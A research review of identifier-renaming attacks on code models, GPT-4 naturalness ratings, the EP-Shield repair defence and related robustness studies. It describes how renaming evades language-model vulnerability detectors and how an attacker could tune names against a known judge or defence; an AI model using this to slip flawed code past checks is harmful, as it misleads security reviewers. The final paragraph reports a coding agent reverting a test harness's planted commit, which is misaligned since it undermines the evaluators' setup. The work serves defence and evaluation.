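Developers' ratings of naturalness are slow to collect, and predictability scores match them only roughly. Mu and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4, rate the naturalness of code produced by four renaming attacks on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of it scored 1 or 2, including the output of ALERT, which programmers in earlier studies had found natural. Mu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, EP-Shield, to find suspicious names and replace them before the code reaches a detector.

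### The questions put to GPT-4

The four attacks were ALERT, MHM, BeamAttack and WIR-Random. WIR-Random picks the names that most affect the target model's output and replaces them at random. Mu and colleagues ran the attacks against three models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) on three tasks: detecting vulnerabilities, spotting equivalent programs and summarising code in a sentence. They kept only the successful attacks, which left more than 50,000 pairs of original and renamed code.

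GPT-4 saw both versions of each program and had to consider two questions:

- How well does the new name fit its role in the program?
- Would the name look reasonable to an experienced programmer, like one that people might use in ordinary code?

Like the raters in ALERT's user study, GPT-4 gave a single score covering both questions. It gave a 2 to the paper's main example, which does badly on both. The attack changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`, which contains a meaningless word, and renamed a method from `copy` to `create`, an ordinary name that clashes with the related function `copyOf`.

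These are the average scores for vulnerability detection:

| Attack | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART | Share scoring 1 or 2 (CodeBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 1.89 | 1.80 | 2.16 | 85.9% |
| ALERT | 1.40 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 96.0% |
| WIR-Random | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 98.8% |
| MHM | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 99.9% |

ALERT still beat MHM, but by much less than in its own user study. ALERT's average of 1.40 comes from a small sample, since the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 222 functions.

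Mu and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the examples from attacks such as ALERT are detectable, by which they seem to mean that those examples scored 1 or 2. For ALERT, that share ranged from 70% to 96%, depending on the model and task. But GPT-4 could compare each example with the original code, while a defender usually has only one version. A defender who saw `create` without the original `copy` might not notice anything wrong.

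### Why the human scores were so much higher

ALERT's names averaged 3.95 in the study by Yang and colleagues and about 4.50 in the one by Tian and colleagues. Mu and colleagues' data are evidence against one possible explanation, that GPT-4 is a biased judge. They asked six practitioners with at least three years of programming experience to score the same test examples. For ALERT, GPT-4 gave the same score as the human raters in 49% of cases and was within one point in 90%.

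GPT-4's average for ALERT over all tasks was 1.94. Even if every disagreement came from a human giving a higher score, by one point in 41% of cases and by the maximum of four points in another 10%, the human average would be only about 1.94 + 0.41 + 0.40 = 2.75. People therefore also gave ALERT low scores in this study, so the conflict is between this study and the two earlier ones.

EP-Shield, which learned to score code from GPT-4's ratings, also scored 1,000 unaltered functions from the vulnerability data. Their average score, calculated from the published percentages, was about 4.26, so the judge did not give low scores to all code.

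The choice of dataset explains at most part of the gap. The vulnerability data came from the OWASP Benchmark, not from FFmpeg and QEMU, but ALERT also scored only 1.65 to 1.69 for spotting equivalent programs and 2.04 to 2.17 for summarisation, which used other datasets. Mu and colleagues did not test the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, so they can't rule out that ALERT finds better names there.

Mu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both rated only successful attacks and showed the original code next to the altered version, so neither practice can explain the gap on its own. But the selection was much stricter in Mu and colleagues' newer study, because ALERT succeeded far less often on OWASP than on the FFmpeg and QEMU code. ALERT has to rename more variables when a detector is hard to fool, so its rare successes may contain worse names. Yang and colleagues' raters saw only short functions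 that were easy to attack.

The published results allow a rough test of this explanation. Across the nine combinations of model and task, ALERT's naturalness score tended to be higher where its attacks succeeded more often (rank correlation 0.80). But much of this comes from the summarisation task. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.37, and only six combinations remain. Scoring ALERT's failed attempts as well would test the explanation better.

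The instructions also differed. Yang and colleagues asked about the original meaning, while Mu and colleagues asked about the name's role in the program. Mu and colleagues' prompt also told GPT-4 that the renamed version was "adversarial", which could have encouraged it to look for faults. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) did not test that word, but it found that a prompt's wording can change how a model judges the same code. Adding a distraction to the prompt cut one GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

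Mu and colleagues used the same prompt for every example, so we can't tell from their results how much the wording mattered. Scoring Yang and colleagues' 100 functions with both sets of instructions, and with and without the word "adversarial", would test this directly.

### How reliable the judges are

Across all attacks and tasks, EP-Shield's scores matched the human scores exactly in 65% of cases and were within one point in 95%. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores hardly vary. Giving every ALERT example a 2 would have come within one point of GPT-4's score more than 90% of the time.

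Correcting for chance can make a large difference to measured agreement. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compared GPT-4-turbo's ratings of code quality with a human's on 200 problems. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.30 even when scores within one point counted as agreement.

Mu and colleagues also misread a Mann–Whitney test, citing p-values below 0.05 as proof that the human and model scores were consistent. A low p-value in this test is evidence that the two sets of scores differ.

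The study's correlations are more convincing. EP-Shield's scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human scores, while perplexity and CodeBLEU had almost none. Some of EP-Shield's correlation may just reflect the obvious contrast between MHM's strange names and ALERT's less strange ones.

A newer model also recognized bad names reliably but was less consistent in matching human ratings of ordinary code. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol score the readability of production code before and after 13 kinds of damaging edit. The model gave a lower score to 99.0% of the Java classes and 95.1% of the Python classes whose names they had shortened, scrambled or replaced with unrelated words. But on six sets of ordinary code that people had rated, its rank correlation with the human scores averaged only 0.537 and ranged from 0.206 to 0.759. A judge like this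 can be trusted to reject `qmp_async_cmd_handler` as a name for a buffer, but it is less certain to judge `queue` as a developer would.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, gave confusing names to the variables and methods in 12 Java classes and had nine models score them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 54%, but GPT-4o mini's by only 10%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, found that judges ranked programs moderately well, but their average scores were 20% to 53% too low. The order of the four attacks is therefore better supported than any particular score, such as ALERT's 1.40.

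Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* reports that up to a third of the developer ratings its researchers examined were self-contradictory.

### Repairing names before detection

EP-Shield is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that Mu and colleagues trained on GPT-4's scores and repairs. It works in three steps:

1. It scores the code it receives, without seeing an original. A score of 2 or below marks the code as probably attacked.
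2. It replaces the suspicious names with ones that fit the code, and leaves everything else alone.
3. The detector reads the repaired code and gives a new answer.

The idea of having a language model undo an attack predates EP-Shield. In *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with added examples of altered code and instructions for reversing the changes. EP-Shield instead protects a separate detector, which needs no retraining.

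It does not always restore the original names. In one published example from the summarisation task, the function's first line changed as follows:

```java
/* original */
public static float float4(int a, int b, int c, int d)

/* after the attack */
public static float f256(int a, int b, int c, int j)

/* after the repair */
public static float calculateFloat(int byte1, int byte2, int byte3, int byte4)
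```

EP-Shield also renamed `a`, `b` and `c`, which the attack had not renamed. The summary of the repaired code matched the reference text slightly better than the summary of the original code did.

Mu and colleagues measured defence success as the share of successful attacks after which the target model gave the right answer again. They compared EP-Shield with repairs by GPT-4 and with adversarial training, and also tried it on RNNS, an attack that was not in its training data. The results for vulnerability detection were:

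| Detector | Adversarial training | GPT-4 repair | EP-Shield | Adversarial training, RNNS | EP-Shield, RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.22% | 98.23% | 95.93% | 73.02% | 99.50% |
| CodeGPT | 88.45% | 95.78% | 93.39% | 66.00% | 97.34% |
| PLBART | 87.51% | 86.06% | 87.24% | 82.35% | 87.32% |

The paper's headline figure of about 95% for vulnerability detection is therefore the CodeBERT result. Against the four familiar attacks, EP-Shield was at most five percentage points better than adversarial training, and on PLBART it was slightly worse. Its advantage was clearest against RNNS, where it outperformed adversarial training by 26 points on CodeBERT and 31 on CodeGPT.

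EP-Shield did less well at identifying a program's author, a task it had not seen, restoring 69% to 77% of the correct answers. New names may remove some of the personal style that this task depends on. RNNS is also a renaming attack, so these tests don't cover attacks that restructure code. Because EP-Shield changes only names, it would not undo NatGVD's changes to a loop or condition.

These rates seem to cover only the repair step, because every function in the test had been attacked. Mu and colleagues don't report how many attacked functions the scoring step catches when it sees only one version. If the scoring step caught 90% and the repair worked on 95% of those, the whole system would stop about 86% of the attacks.

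It is also unclear how much natural names contribute. An attack finds particular names that mislead a detector, so almost any replacement might break the attack. Even before its extra training, the Qwen model's repairs restored 64% to 81% of CodeBERT's correct answers in spotting equivalent programs. Replacing every name with a neutral one, such as `var1`, would have been a useful control.

With a cut-off of 2, EP-Shield wrongly flagged 3.91% of unaltered functions from the vulnerability data, 6.07% from the equivalent-program data and 9.47% from the summarisation data. For the vulnerability data, raising the cut-off to 3 increased the rate to 7.29%, and a cut-off of 4 would have increased it to 62.27%.

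Even a false-alarm rate of 3.91% would matter in practice. If one submitted function in a thousand had been attacked, EP-Shield would raise about 39 false alarms for each attack it could catch. A false alarm does little harm if the detector just reads a copy with clearer names, but those names could also make a correct answer wrong. Mu and colleagues don't report how accurate the detectors were on unaltered code after repair.

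Repair may also fail when a wrong name is plausible. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to turn scrambled code back into readable code. The researchers had given physics variables misleading names, such as "attraction" for a repulsive force. In a 130-line program, the model kept every wrong name. When the code was readable to begin with, the model caught some false names by following the mathematics. A repair tool that checks only whether a name sounds normal would miss plausible wrong names.

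### When attacks can use the score

Mu and colleagues suggest that future renaming attacks use their score as a constraint. If only examples with a score of at least 3 counted, the success rates of two attacks they tested against the CodeBERT detector would fall from 41.94% to almost zero for MHM and from 1.67% to about 0.07% for ALERT.

These are only the natural-looking examples that the attacks found by chance. An attack that checked the judge's score during its search could find more, but it would also find bad names that the judge wrongly scores highly. If a judge gave high scores to 4% of bad names and its errors were independent, a list of 30 bad names, as long as one of ALERT's candidate lists, would contain at least one with a high score 71% of the time.

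A high score from GPT-4 is weaker evidence of realism when the attack has searched for code that GPT-4 rates highly. This problem doesn't affect the low scores in this study, because none of the four attacks used GPT-4's ratings. To evaluate an attack that did, researchers would need a judge whose ratings the attack hadn't used, and preferably human raters as well. EP-Shield would be a poor choice for that second judge, because it was trained on GPT-4's scores and probably makes some of the same errors.

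Mu and colleagues tested EP-Shield on examples that the attacks had made against unprotected models. An attacker who knew about EP-Shield could search for names that it leaves in place and that still mislead the detector. EP-Shield's low cost would help this attacker. Mu and colleagues estimate that running GPT-4 on every query in one ALERT attack, which averages more than 2,000 queries in their example, would cost about $18. Anyone with a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model could run the same search on their own computer for much less.

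## Whether tests and training with unrealistic edits are good enough

In Mu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 scored most of the renamed code 1 or 2 out of 5 for naturalness, though all of those programs had fooled a model. Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. Some accept any edit that preserves the code's behaviour as a fair test, while others argue that unrealistic edits exaggerate the danger and lead developers to fix the wrong weaknesses.

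### Why any edit might be a fair test

If a variable called `qmp_async_cmd_handler` hides a flaw from a detector, the attacker needs a more natural name only if somebody will read the code. Often nobody will. For example, a company may scan thousands of open-source packages and read hardly any of them, so the detector may be the only check on the rest.

Unrealistic edits can also test a detector's understanding of flaws. As in metamorphic testing, Risse and Böhme expect a detector that classifies a function correctly to give the same answer after any edit that leaves the flaw in place. If an added comment changes the answer, the detector must have relied on something other than the flaw, whether or not a developer would have written that comment. Risse and Böhme accept that a simple tool could undo some of their edits before the code reached a detector, but they used the edits to find out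 what detectors had learned, not to imitate an attacker.

This is a very strict standard. Misleading names also confuse experienced developers, who understand ordinary code. A detector that fails once on strange code may likewise still understand ordinary code, but an attacker could exploit the failure by getting the detector to analyze strange code.

Those who want realistic edits reply that a detector's performance on strange code is weak evidence of how it will perform on the code it usually sees. In Le-Cong and colleagues' study, for example, unnatural edits made repair tools look less stable than they were. A team that retrains its detector on random names may also protect it against names that never occur, while ordinary refactoring still misleads it. Even without human reviewers, a defender can treat strangeness as a warning sign, as EP-Shield does.

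### What reviewers notice

The case for realism often rests on the assumption that reviewers will stop code that looks odd. The available experiments test whether developers notice a vulnerability during review, which is slightly different.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Each version of the code had one of two flaws. It either put text from a user straight into a database command, which lets an attacker change the command (an SQL injection), or accepted a negative number that gave the user an unfair benefit. The participants didn't know the study was about security until they had finished the review. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and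 let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Missing range check | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

At first, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection and 21% found the missing range check, so the SQL injection was about three times as likely to be found. Braz and colleagues say seven times, but that is the ratio of the odds.

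*Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) confirmed that instructions matter in a later experiment with 150 participants. Reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code. Security gets little attention in ordinary reviews. Braz and colleagues cite a study of the Chromium browser in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

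Reviewers in the 2021 experiment missed many flaws that nobody had disguised, so an attacker may not need natural code to keep a reviewer from finding a flaw. But a reviewer can reject strange code without finding the flaw in it. One participant looked mainly for good programming practices at first and found the vulnerability only after the warning. A reviewer like this might well object to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`.

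Strange code could also make a reviewer suspicious, much as the warning did. Only 20 of the 80 people who had missed a flaw found it after the warning. If strange code has a similar effect, it would stop an attacker mainly because reviewers rejected the code, not because they found the flaw. Neither experiment measured how often reviewers would reject it. A direct test would put the same flaw into natural and unnatural versions of a change and count how many reviewers approved each.

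### Training on unrealistic examples in three other fields

Unrealistic examples take much less time to make than realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed attacks on three kinds of model. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic ones. The gap was largest for malware, where a realistic example took 45.3 seconds and an unrealistic one 0.002 seconds. If training on unrealistic examples gave the same protection, nobody would need to train on realistic ones.

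The researchers trained models on each kind of example and then attacked them realistically:

- For text, the unrealistic attack changed letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack swapped words for synonyms and produced "faintly executed comedy".
- For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the detector read statistics about network traffic. The unrealistic attack changed these numbers freely, while the realistic one kept them consistent, for instance by changing the number of bytes along with the number of packets.
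- For malware, the unrealistic attacks changed only the numbers that the detector read. The realistic attack edited the Windows program itself and ran it to check that it still worked.

The table shows how many realistic adversarial examples each model classified correctly:

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
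| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection in the botnet tests and almost none in the malware tests. In the text tests, it gave between an eighth and a third of the available improvement, and between a third and just over half against a second synonym attack. Using four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help in the text or malware tests.

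To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which unrealistic and realistic attacks moved an example in the space of numbers that the model uses. For text and botnets, the directions were nearly the same, with average similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39.

They also compared how far each attack moved an example. If x is the original example, x̂ the altered one, and x* the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants, then

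aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, x*),

where D is the distance between two examples. In the text tests, both kinds of attack scored between 0.78 and 0.90. In the malware test, the realistic attack scored 42.26 and the unrealistic ones about 0.02, so they prepared the model for far smaller changes than it later faced.

The direction in which an attack changes examples seems to matter more than how far it moves them. On the Neris botnet data, the realistic attack moved examples about four times as far as the unrealistic one, but training on the unrealistic examples still gave complete protection against the realistic attack. Both attacks made their largest change to the amount of data sent from network port 443, so a model that learned not to rely on that number would resist both.

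The explanation is plausible, but the three tests also differed in other ways. The text and botnet models were neural networks, while the malware detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. One of the unrealistic malware attacks had to find its examples using a separate neural network, so they may have been poorly suited to the random forest. The training procedure also differed between fields. The results show that unrealistic examples are sometimes good enough, but they don't provide a reliable way to predict when.

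None of the models read source code. A team with a vulnerability detector could make a small batch of realistic examples, train the detector on unrealistic ones, and check whether it does better on the realistic batch. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in a small test, no amount of them will. That goes beyond their evidence, which covers two fields and a fourfold increase in the number of examples, but it is a sensible reason to run the small test first.

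### Training against one edit and testing with another

Risse and Böhme did test vulnerability detectors, which did worse on unfamiliar kinds of edit after training on one kind. The 11 kinds included random parameter names, added comments, extra white space and code that never runs. These are the average changes from each detector's score on unaltered code, in percentage points:

| Edited code | FFmpeg and QEMU (accuracy) | VulDeePecker (F1) |
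|---|---|---|
| Test code only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Training and test code, same edit | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Training and test code, different edits | −3.2 | −5.9 |

VulDeePecker is a second set of C and C++ code whose flaws are mostly memory-related. In the retraining results for ALERT, a defence also failed against unfamiliar names, but here the failure extends across different kinds of edit.

Training on a variety of edits helped the detectors recover part of the lost accuracy. Each training function received a random edit of any kind except the one used in the test. Some kinds resembled one another, such as different ways of adding comments, so the left-out edit was not always completely new to the detector.

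These results are evidence against training on a narrow range of edits, not against unrealistic edits. Risse and Böhme say their edits were natural because, under a statistical model, all but the random parameter names were about as predictable as the original code, or more so. But this model predicted each token from only the one before it, and one of the edits that passed this test pasted unrelated code from the training set into a comment. Le-Cong and colleagues also found that scoring only the edited version of a function can't separate natural edits from unnatural ones. So the experiment doesn't show whether training on edits that developers find natural would carry over better.

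The losses are also much smaller than the success rates of targeted attacks. These edits lowered the CodeBERT detector's accuracy on FFmpeg and QEMU by an average of 3.4 points, while ALERT fooled a similar detector on more than half of the functions it had classified correctly. Part of the difference is because accuracy understates the effect of edits, but Risse and Böhme also didn't search for the version of each function most likely to fool the detector.

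### Telling a flaw from its repair

A detector should keep its answer when an edit leaves the flaw in place and change it when an edit removes the flaw. To test the second requirement, Risse and Böhme collected the repaired versions of the vulnerable functions in the FFmpeg and QEMU data. Their dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 13,100 pairs. Developers wrote both versions in each pair, so the test code is realistic.

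The six detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on the usual test functions but only 43.4% on the pairs. A detector that gave both versions of every function the same answer would score exactly 50%, because it would be right about one of them. On balanced pairs,

accuracy = (share of flawed versions flagged + 1 − share of repaired versions flagged) / 2.

A score below 50% therefore means a detector flagged the repaired versions more often than the flawed ones. CodeBERT did worst, at 29.4%, and VulBERTa did best, at 52.7%. Risse and Böhme don't explain why some detectors flagged the repaired versions more often. Training on the pairs raised the average to 59.8%, but those detectors scored only 55.9% on the usual test functions.

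Incorrect labels account for part of the poor result. The researchers checked 100 functions that the dataset labelled vulnerable. They found a flaw in 68 and no flaw in 23, and couldn't decide about the other nine. If a quarter of the pairs have no flaw in either version, even a perfect detector would score only about 87%, which is still twice the detectors' average.

The pairs reveal a weakness that behaviour-preserving edits can't, however natural the edits are. A detector that flagged every function would have an evasion rate of zero, because it would never miss a flaw after an edit, but it would be useless. Evasion tests should therefore be combined with a test on repaired code. CyberGym already includes one, so an agent can't succeed there by calling everything vulnerable.

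### Edits that help a detector find the flaw

Attack studies usually start from flaws that a detector has found, so they can only count the ones it misses after the code is edited. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, also counted flaws that were found only after the edits. They tested 15 language models on vulnerable files in four programming languages, before and after edits meant to make the code harder to understand. A model succeeded only if it named the right type of vulnerability.

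The table gives shares of all cases. The first column is the average of the 15 models' published detection rates.

| Language | Found before | Found before, missed after | Missed before, found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% |

In C, the models no longer detected about 58% of the flaws they had originally found, but they found almost as many new ones, so the overall detection rate fell by only 1.3 percentage points. An attack study would report the 58% as the evasion rate, which matters to an attacker with one particular flaw to hide. A company that scans a large codebase cares more about the overall detection rate.

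Li and colleagues suggest that the changes sometimes removed misleading surface clues and let a model focus on the flaw. Models may also report vulnerabilities more often when code looks odd. When the researchers counted any reported vulnerability as a success, even one of the wrong type, one model's detection rate on the C files rose from 39% to 80% after one kind of change. This scoring covers only vulnerable files, so a model that raised more alarms on any code would appear to improve. Making the same changes to safe files would show whether false alarms also increased.

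The researchers' conclusions about coding agents conflict. They call agents substantially more robust than ordinary language models in one place, but say in another that the changes affected both almost equally. They tested agents on only 40 files, chosen because ordinary models' results on them had changed the most, so the results don't give a reliable estimate of agents' robustness on typical code.

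In another study from December 2025, Wu and colleagues compared six language models and UniXcoder, a smaller model they had trained as a detector. They found little connection between accuracy on unaltered code and robustness to edits. UniXcoder was the most accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.85, and the second most robust, with an average relative change in accuracy of about 6%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed least, by about 4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed most, by about 19%.

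This result seems to conflict with the ALERT and CODA studies, where weak detectors were easier to fool. But the six language models all had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.66, which is too narrow a range to reveal much of a connection between accuracy and robustness. GPT-4o's results also varied by language. Under four of the attacks, its accuracy fell by an average of 6.3% on C code but rose by 6.7% on C++, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to low accuracy before one of those attacks. The study is a good reason to measure robustness separately from accuracy, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated in general.

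### Random variants instead of a worst-case search

Testers can also apply edits at random and see how performance changes on average. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Jagged Frontier* with AI agents that repair reported problems in real Python projects. For each variant, their program drew three of 14 kinds of edit and applied them at random places, without using the agent's results to choose them.

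They tested four models with two harnesses on two benchmarks, which gave 16 combinations. For each of 54 problems, an agent made 20 attempts on the original code and one attempt on each of 20 variants. The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler harness, and three of the 26 problems in that test accounted for about two thirds of it. The edits also raised the cost of successful repairs by up to 22.9%.

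The choice of one attempt per variant follows from a short calculation. An agent's results vary because some variants are harder than others and because the agent itself is unpredictable. Let σ² be the variance in success probability between variants, ν the average variance between repeated attempts on the same variant, K the number of attempts per variant, and R the total number of attempts. The variance of the estimated success rate is then

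(Kσ² + ν) / R.

Suppose σ² is 0.02, ν is 0.10 and the budget is 20 attempts. One attempt on each of 20 variants gives a variance of 0.006, or a standard error of about 7.7 percentage points. Five attempts on each of four variants give a variance of 0.010, or a standard error of 10 points. With a fixed budget, testing new variants therefore gives a more precise estimate than repeating attempts on old ones.

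Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on the damage such edits can do, since an attacker who chose the edits deliberately could do at least as much. If an agent can solve 19 variants of a problem but not the twentieth, random testing gives a success rate of 95%, while an attacker would use the twentieth every time. With only one attempt per variant, though, the tester can't tell whether the twentieth is harder or the agent was unlucky.

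Random sampling didn't make the test realistic, because the researchers drew all 14 kinds of edit with equal probability, not in the proportions that developers make them. They had designed some edits, such as wrapping a block in `if True`, as unnatural stress tests. The agents were also repairing known problems, so the size of the drop in performance may not apply to finding vulnerabilities.

Unnatural edits also caused a practical problem. Some variants contained decoys, pieces of unused code with words from the problem report. When a variant had too many decoys, the agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original repository, so the researchers had to limit the number. In one run, an agent checked the project's history, found the commit that had added the edits, and reversed it. Even with no human reviewer, the edits had to look ordinary enough for the agent to leave them alone.
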